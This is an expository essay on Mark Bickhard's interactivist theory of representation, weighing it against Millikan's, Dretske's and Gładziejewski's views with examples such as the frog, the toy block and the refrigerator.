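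A system can also detect a discrepancy without detecting a falsehood. Bielecka and Miłkowski's example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. It responds when the engine runs too fast or too slow, but they deny that it represents anything. In their view, a controller represents only if a further mechanism tracks whether its signals are accurate, for instance by comparing two independent speed indicators. Bickhard can instead exclude the governor because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. But then the frog's response to a miss is a response to falsity, rather than just to a mismatch, only because the frog maintains itself. His account therefore relies heavily on self-maintenance, a thin norm that also applies to a candle flame.

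### Can history supply the norm?

The philosopher Ruth Millikan also explains representation by function, but she bases function on history. In her theory, kidneys have the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured ancestral kidneys that did so. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the history of learning in a similar way. In his theory, an internal state may indicate a condition on which a movement's success depends. If learning gives the state control of the movement because it indicates that condition, the state comes to represent the condition.

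Millikan considered a lion that forms when molecules happen to come together, and that matches a lion in the zoo molecule for molecule. Its heart pumps as well as the other lion's but has no function, because it has no evolutionary history. Defenders of the theory accept this odd result because they consider the account powerful enough to justify it.

Bickhard also objects that the two lions have all the same causal powers, so having a function in Millikan's sense makes no difference to what happens. The past can affect the future only through the present, and in the present the lions are identical. He concludes that Millikan has not explained how function fits into the causal order. He makes the same point about the first organ to do something useful for its owner. Millikan's theory gives it no function, although it may work exactly like a descendant's organ that has one. In the *Synthese*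 article, Bickhard also argues that the theory is circular, because selection depends on this early usefulness, which is already normative.

Millikan's historical account of function explains why kidneys exist at all, and why a failed kidney is still supposed to filter blood. Bickhard acknowledges the appeal of this, and his own account of the failed kidney removes only the second advantage. The objection that history makes no present difference does not refute Millikan. A sunburn may differ from a lamp burn only in its past, and nobody doubts that sunburns are natural. She can say that a function explains how an organ came to be there, and leave what the organ does now to physiology. She can also answer the charge of circularity, since selection requires only the plain fact that some variants leave more offspring.

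A historical theory also has less trouble with reproduction. Pacific salmon die after they spawn, so spawning does nothing to maintain the salmon. Selection explains the function of spawning, but Bickhard would have to say that spawning contributes to some larger system, such as the lineage.

Bickhard objects to Dretske that the correlation between an internal state and an outside condition cannot cause anything in an organism that has no access to it. But the correlation can help shape an organism that doesn't know about it. If the state usually occurs when food is present, the movement it triggers will usually bring food, and the reward will strengthen the connection between state and movement. Bickhard's frog also depends on a correlation, because it would starve if A did not usually go with flies.

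Bickhard also argues that organisms cannot consult their evolutionary history, or generally their learning history, to find out what their states should represent. This objection is weaker than it looks, because his frog can't consult its implicit content either. His account does better with a lion that has just come into existence. If the lion leaps at a zebra and lands on a painted fence, it seems to have made a mistake. Bickhard can call this a mistake because the lion's present organisation determines what it anticipates, while a theory that bases content on history can't, because the lion has no history.

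### Accident, luck and clumsiness

Basing function on present contributions creates a problem with accidents. Suppose a beetle with a damaged leg falls behind the others and so escapes the bird that eats them. Its limp helps keep it alive, so by Bickhard's definition the limp serves a function. In a note to the *Synthese* article, Bickhard mentions accidental contributions as a challenge and leaves his answer to a book he was then preparing. His distinction between serving a function and having one already provides part of an answer. Nothing else in the beetle presupposes the limp, so the limp doesn't have the function of evading birds. The case is easy for Millikan, who can deny that the limp has a function because selection never favoured limping.

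Anticipations can also succeed by luck. Suppose the frog flicks at a pellet, misses it and catches a fly it had not detected. Whether its anticipation was true depends on which conditions it presupposed, and Bickhard defines these in two ways. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, they are the conditions under which the activity succeeds. The flick succeeded, so those conditions held and the anticipation was true. This definition implies that no action can succeed through a false anticipation, yet someone who misremembers where a café is may find a different one on the way and get her coffee.

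In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard says instead that they are the conditions that make a contribution likely. A pellet where the fly should be makes success unlikely, so the frog's anticipation was false and the frog was lucky. This verdict seems better, but how likely a flick is to succeed depends on the range of situations considered. The likelihood may differ between this corner of the pond, all the ponds where such frogs now live, and the ponds where their ancestors evolved. If the ancestral ponds set the standard, the theory again depends on history.

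Clumsiness creates the opposite difficulty. The fly is where it should be, but a muscle cramps and the tongue misses. Bickhard writes that if an interaction does not proceed as indicated, its content was false, but here the surroundings did not cause the failure. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that actions can fail for many reasons besides misrepresentation.

Bickhard could count a working muscle among the presupposed conditions, since he allows that some are internal to the organism. But then the false content would be about the frog, and he says that an anticipation's content is about the environment. He could also rely on the definition in terms of likelihood, so that the frog's anticipation was true even though the flick failed. That fits his view that error detection is fallible, but he would have to give up the claim that a failed interaction always shows the content to be false.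 After a single miss, the frog could find out whether the fly was absent or the tongue was at fault only by interacting further.

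## From simple anticipations to perception, objects, numbers and language

A frog that looks again after a miss uses one interaction to prepare for another. Bickhard thinks that enough links of this kind can account for what people know about objects, numbers and one another. In *Levels of Representationality*, he argues that theorists exaggerate the distance between this knowledge and what bacteria and frogs do by assuming a single gulf between minds and everything else. He instead describes ten levels of representation. At the lowest, an observer merely finds it useful to talk about a lawnmower as if it wanted something. Activities with presuppositions come next, and objects, learning, language and consciousness come several levels further up. The levels are not stages of evolution, and he says he could have merged several of them for other purposes.

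People also keep the simpler forms of anticipation. Bickhard describes a man who is always cautious around women, as though they were dangerous. If asked, he may deny it and say he is lonely and drawn to them. His behaviour presupposes a danger he has never put into words, much as the frog's tongue-flick presupposes a fly. The same man can also wonder what is in a closed refrigerator, which requires more than a readiness to act on what is in front of him.

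### Situation knowledge

Anticipations can branch. A frog with two flies and a worm within reach, for example, has three at once. They can also be conditional. Even when no fly is present, the frog's nervous system is organised so that detecting one would make the frog ready to flick its tongue. One interaction can also create the conditions for the next. In Bickhard's example, he has to open the refrigerator door before he can get a drink. In an animal that can link many such steps, the anticipations form a web, which Bickhard calls situation knowledge. It covers what the animal could do now and what each act would make possible next. These possibilities change whenever the animal or its surroundings do, so the animal has to keep updating the web.

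An agent with such a web can work out why an interaction failed, which the frog couldn't do from a single miss. A person who reaches into the refrigerator and finds no bottle can look for it or feel along the shelf. Both acts presuppose that the bottle is there, but only feeling for it depends on a steady hand. If both fail, the bottle is probably gone. She then stops expecting to pour herself a drink or offer one to a guest, so one discovery changes her anticipations about acts she hasn't tried.

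### A toy block and the number three

A child's toy block offers many possible interactions. The child can look at each side, turn the block over or squeeze it, and from any of these she can get to any other, as when she turns the block to see its back. The possibilities therefore form a cluster within her situation knowledge. All the interactions remain available if she drops the block, chews it, leaves it in another room or puts it away in the toy box, although she may first have to go back to the room or open the box. They disappear if someone burns or crushes the block. According to Bickhard, who takes most of this account from Piaget, the child represents the block by having a cluster of anticipations that is interconnected in this way and persists through some changes but not others.

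This explains why a child who sees only the front of a block is ready to find a back, but it is less clear how the account distinguishes one block from another. If a parent secretly replaces the block with an exact duplicate while the toy box is shut, all the child's anticipations about handling it still succeed, yet she is wrong if she thinks this is the block she chewed yesterday. Bickhard could say that her anticipations presuppose a single lasting object, but the success of her play doesn't require one, since she can play just as well with the duplicate. He would have to find some other interaction that depends on which block it is, such as asking the parent.

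Numbers raise a different problem, because an agent can't handle the number three as it would a physical object. Bickhard looks for it in the agent's own processes. Suppose a system tries a way of reaching a goal three times and, if it still fails, passes control to another process. Its activity is an instance of three, but the system cannot represent this, because it interacts with the world and not with itself. Bickhard therefore adds a second system, which interacts with the first much as the first interacts with the world. The second system can differentiate processes that stop after three tries from those that don't, and can form anticipations about them. A third level could do the same with the second, and so on.

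The example answers the objection that a theory based on interaction cannot account for abstractions because there is nothing abstract to interact with. But it falls far short of explaining arithmetic. The second system might anticipate that the first will give up after its next failure, and a fourth try would then prove it wrong, but that anticipation is about only one process. A child who understands three can also find it in three apples or three knocks, and knows that it comes between two and four. A theory of arithmetic would have to explain how she connects these, and how she can grasp that there is no last number when every process she has run has ended. It would also have to explain why "three and four make seven" is necessarily true, when an anticipation about a process can turn out false.

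### Perception and learning

Bickhard defines perception by its purpose. Perceptual interactions are those that an agent engages in mainly to update its situation knowledge. Looking and listening are the usual examples, but he also includes moving a branch aside to see what is behind it, reading an X-ray and running a chemical test. Conversely, an eye movement can serve some other purpose, such as signalling to a friend. Most theories of perception start instead with input, such as light, which receptors turn into signals that encode features of the scene for the brain to process. Bickhard rejects these encodings. In his account, the interaction provides contact with the surroundings, and the content lies in the anticipations that result. For example, seeing a block at a glance means becoming ready for everything that one could do with it.

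He applies this to simpler features too. The image of a straight edge falls on the retina's receptors in a slightly irregular pattern, crossing the middle of some and just missing others. If the eye moves along the edge, the pattern stays the same, but along a curved edge it changes. Seeing a line as straight therefore involves anticipating that the pattern would stay the same if the eye moved along it, even if the eye never does.

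Bickhard's account of seeing red is similar. Red-sensitive receptors are densest in the centre of the retina, so each shift of gaze changes the pattern in which a red spot stimulates them. These changes form what mathematicians call a group, because keeping the gaze still changes nothing, two shifts in a row have the same effect as some single shift, and reversing a shift undoes its effect. On this account, to see a spot as red is to anticipate the group of changes that looking around it would produce. But the changes for green have the same structure, since that structure comes from how the eyes move. Red must therefore differ from green in the particular patterns, which depend on which receptors respond to red light. Bickhard can say that the receptors supply only contact, but he then has to show that the anticipations for red differ from those for green.

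Bickhard's account also has difficulty explaining why two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them. If seeing were simply updating situation knowledge, measuring the lines should end the illusion. Perhaps the visual system keeps some anticipations that the person's other knowledge cannot correct. Situation knowledge would then be less unified than the image of a single web suggests.

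Bickhard applies the same model to learning in *Learning is Scaffolded Construction*, where he argues that learners have to construct their knowledge. An anticipation is a way of being organised for interaction, and the world cannot impose such an organisation on a passive learner. He therefore rejects all of the standard picture, in which knowledge is a bank of encodings and learning is the transfer of new ones into it. Since learners cannot know beforehand whether a new construction will work, they have to try it and drop or change it if it fails. Bickhard calls this evolutionary epistemology, after Donald Campbell, because knowledge grows by variation and selection. He explains development by the way earlier constructions provide material for later ones and limit what the learner can build next.

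Fodor held that learning only recombines existing concepts. Bickhard argues instead that learning by trial and selection can produce a new organisation, which has new presuppositions and so new content. But trial and selection doesn't by itself favour interactivism, because a correspondence theorist can also hold that learners try things and keep what works. It also needs good first guesses, since children often pick up a word after hearing it once or twice, which leaves little room for trial and error. Bickhard allows for guesses with partial foresight, but says that they need a good deal of further explanation.

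### Language as action on a shared situation

Bickhard holds that an utterance is an interaction, although language looks like a clear case of encoding, in which a speaker puts a thought into words and a listener takes it out again. The speaker interacts partly with the listener's mind. If the speaker interacted with nothing else, it would be hard to explain how someone can understand an order without obeying it, or a statement without believing it.

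Bickhard finds the rest of the answer in the problem of interacting with other people. Ann can sit on a chair whatever anyone thinks, but what she can do with Ben depends on how Ben understands the situation, including how he thinks Ann understands it. A standard example is a phone call that breaks off. If both call back, both find the line busy, and if both wait, nothing happens, so what each should do depends on what the other will do. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such coordination problems, and the philosopher David Lewis explained conventions as solutions to them. One such convention is that whoever made the original call calls back.

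Lewis defined conventions as regularities in behaviour. Bickhard needs a definition that also covers conventions that exist only once, between two people, for a minute. When Ann's understanding of their situation fits with Ben's, and neither is deceiving the other, he says they have a situation convention, a convention about what the situation is. If they have been talking about Ben's sister, they both take "she" to mean the sister. Utterances change such conventions. A chairperson who calls a meeting to order changes what everyone in the room can do next, and a speaker who brings up a new topic changes what "it" will refer to. Language is itself a conventional system for acting on conventions. The three nouns in the title of the 1980 book, *Cognition, Convention, and Communication*, correspond to each person's knowledge of the situation, the fit between one person's knowledge and another's,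 and action on what they share.

The effect of an utterance depends on the situation as much as on the words. Bickhard compares utterances to mathematical functions. Adding three, for example, gives a different result for each starting number. Adding three is neither odd nor even, although the number it produces is one or the other. Similarly, he says, utterances are not true or false, but the understanding they produce may be.

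Bickhard illustrates the dependence on context with an example from the linguist Barbara Partee, in which a man who gave his paycheck to his wife is wiser than a man who gave it to his mistress. The second man gave away his own paycheck, so "it" cannot refer to the first man's. In Bickhard's view, "it" calls up "his paycheck" again in a new context, where "his" applies to the second man. He thinks all words depend on context to some degree, including names, since many people are called John. The example is a problem for anyone who treats words as labels for things. It is less of a problem for linguists who explain meaning by truth conditions, because they can say that "it" stands for a rule assigning each man his own paycheck.

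Denying that utterances are true or false creates a problem. Suppose Ann says that the shop is open, Ben doesn't believe her, and the shop is shut. They don't share an understanding that the shop is open, yet Ann has said something false. Bickhard could reply that they share the understanding that Ann has made this claim, but that understanding is true. The falsehood has to be in what Ann claimed, which is hard to separate from what her utterance meant.

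Human thought also has a structure that a web of anticipations doesn't obviously have. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor concluded that thoughts contain separate representations of John, Mary and loving, as sentences contain words. Bickhard replies that things can vary independently without being separate parts. A dance can be smooth or jerky, and fast or slow, but its smoothness and speed aren't separate parts of it. He also mentions chords made of pure tones, but these fit Fodor's view better, since each tone can sound alone. The dance example is enough to show that Fodor's conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't explain how a web of anticipations distinguishes loving from being loved.

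Bickhard has more to offer on grammar. To change part of someone's situation knowledge, an utterance has to pick out that part and specify the change, so it needs something like a subject and a predicate. He uses this idea against Noam Chomsky, who argued that children could not learn a language unless something limited the grammars they might consider. Chomsky claimed that experience does not supply the limits and concluded that they are innate. Bickhard replies that the limits could come from what utterances have to do. A child who ignores such a limit fails to make herself understood and can learn from the failure, much as people learn to repair engines. Because Chomsky argues by elimination, this other possible source exposes a gap in his argument. It does not settle whether what utterances have to do explains the limits that languages actually have. Bickhard says that he has derived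 some of these limits, which restrict grammatical relations to local parts of a structure.

### Is guiding action enough?

This whole account, from objects to language, rests on the claim that a readiness for interaction is already a representation. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*, agrees that representations guide action but points out that other things do too. He follows the philosopher William Ramsey in requiring anyone who calls an inner state a representation to show that it functions as one. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and this is its function, but it only passes on the effect of the pull and doesn't represent it.

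Gładziejewski argues that Bickhard's anticipations fail this test. A scientist who knows about an animal's readiness, the action it leads to and the conditions for success can already explain what the animal does and why it succeeds or fails. Saying that the readiness represents those conditions adds nothing to the explanation. He also argues that calling the content implicit doesn't help, because this assumes that there is content.

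Gładziejewski's best example is about three people who have to get from one point to another in a strange city. A local leads the first, the second follows a trail of little red balls, and the third has a map. All three have something to guide them, but he says only the third uses a representation, because the map works by having a structure that resembles the city's. If someone altered the map so that it matched less well, its user would do worse. He concludes that a representation must guide action by means of such a resemblance. All three people can discover that they are lost, but only the third discovers an error in a representation by doing so.

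Oguz and Bickhard (2018) state their answer in the title of their reply, *Representing is something that we do, not a structure that we "use"*. If they are right, the representation is not in the guide, the balls or the map. The woman who follows the balls anticipates finding another one round the corner and eventually arriving at the right place. If children have moved the balls, she is wrong about where the trail leads. On this view, all three walkers represent the city, and the map is just a more flexible aid. Gładziejewski himself grants that maps need readers and so can be a model for representations in the brain only with qualification.

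He therefore turns to emulators, which in Rick Grush's theory are inner models of the body that the brain uses to control movement. An emulator needs no reader, and it guides movement well only to the extent that its workings resemble the body's, so it supports his case better than the map does. But an emulator also produces anticipations that the brain can compare with sensory feedback, so Bickhard can use it to support his own view. Stojanov and Bickhard (2004), in *Representation*, had already asked how Grush could account for the normativity of emulators. Resemblance alone doesn't provide it, as Bickhard had argued against Cummins.

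The reply deals with the walkers, but it doesn't so easily answer another of Gładziejewski's cases. Randall Beer evolved a simulated agent that has a simple eye and a small neural network and moves sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Beer found nothing in the network that worked like a model of the surroundings or a detector for either shape. Yet patterns of activity leading to catching and to avoiding seem to compete until one wins, and each action can fail. Gładziejewski argues that these patterns count as representations by Bickhard's criteria, and that the criteria are therefore too broad.

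Bickhard could deny that Beer's agent represents because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. But then an animal with the same network would represent, even though its behaviour had the same explanation. A better answer is that a pattern that leads to an action is an anticipation only if the agent is also ready for the action to go a certain way, so that a different outcome affects it. Gładziejewski notes that Bickhard sometimes adds a requirement like this. It may exclude Beer's agent, but it may also exclude the bacterium, which Bickhard wants to count as representing. Gładziejewski would still object that a robot doesn't begin to represent merely because its designer lets it register its failures.

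Situation knowledge helps Bickhard say more about what the notion of content explains. When the woman at the refrigerator finds the bottle gone, she revises her anticipations about pouring, offering and shopping together. These actions involve different movements, but the anticipations all presuppose the bottle. A scientist who ignored this shared content would have to treat each revision as a separate fact. This defence works for webs of anticipations but not for a single readiness, so it supports representation in people more than in frogs. The appeal to webs also gives Gładziejewski part of what he wants. A web that links opening the door to getting a drink succeeds because the kitchen is arranged that way, which looks like a resemblance between the web's structure and the structure of what is possible. Bickhard can accept this resemblance as a result of the anticipations being true, while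 denying that it gives them their content.

### Tests and later work

The model has grown faster than the evidence for it. In 2009 Bickhard listed memory, motivation, emotion, consciousness, rationality and persons among the topics it covered, and he left many details to *The Whole Person*, which he published in 2025. Also in 2025, Gregoromichelaki and colleagues used the model in work on language and AI. In the 2009 manifesto, Bickhard acknowledges that researchers have tested the model at only a few of the points where it could be checked against evidence. For these tests he cites Wu (1993) and *The Development of Structural Complexity in the Child's Concept of Family* (Wedemeyer, Bickhard and Cooper, 1989).

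Wedemeyer and colleagues interviewed 168 children about what a family is. There were 28 boys and 28 girls at each of three of Piaget's stages, and half of each group came from intact families and half from divorced ones. The researchers scored the interviews for the conceptual level of the child's answers and for the dimensions the child used to structure the concept. This design can show whether the concept grows more complex from stage to stage and whether sex or divorce makes a difference, but not whether the concept consists of anticipations, because a concept built from encodings could grow more complex too.

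Bickhard's account of perception would allow a more direct test. If seeing a line as straight means anticipating an unchanging pattern as the eye moves along it, experience with altered patterns should change what people see. An experimenter could track a person's eyes and shift a curved line on a screen so that its pattern on the retina stayed the same. After enough practice, the line should begin to look straight. If the person learned to anticipate the unchanging pattern but still saw the line as curved, that would count against the account.
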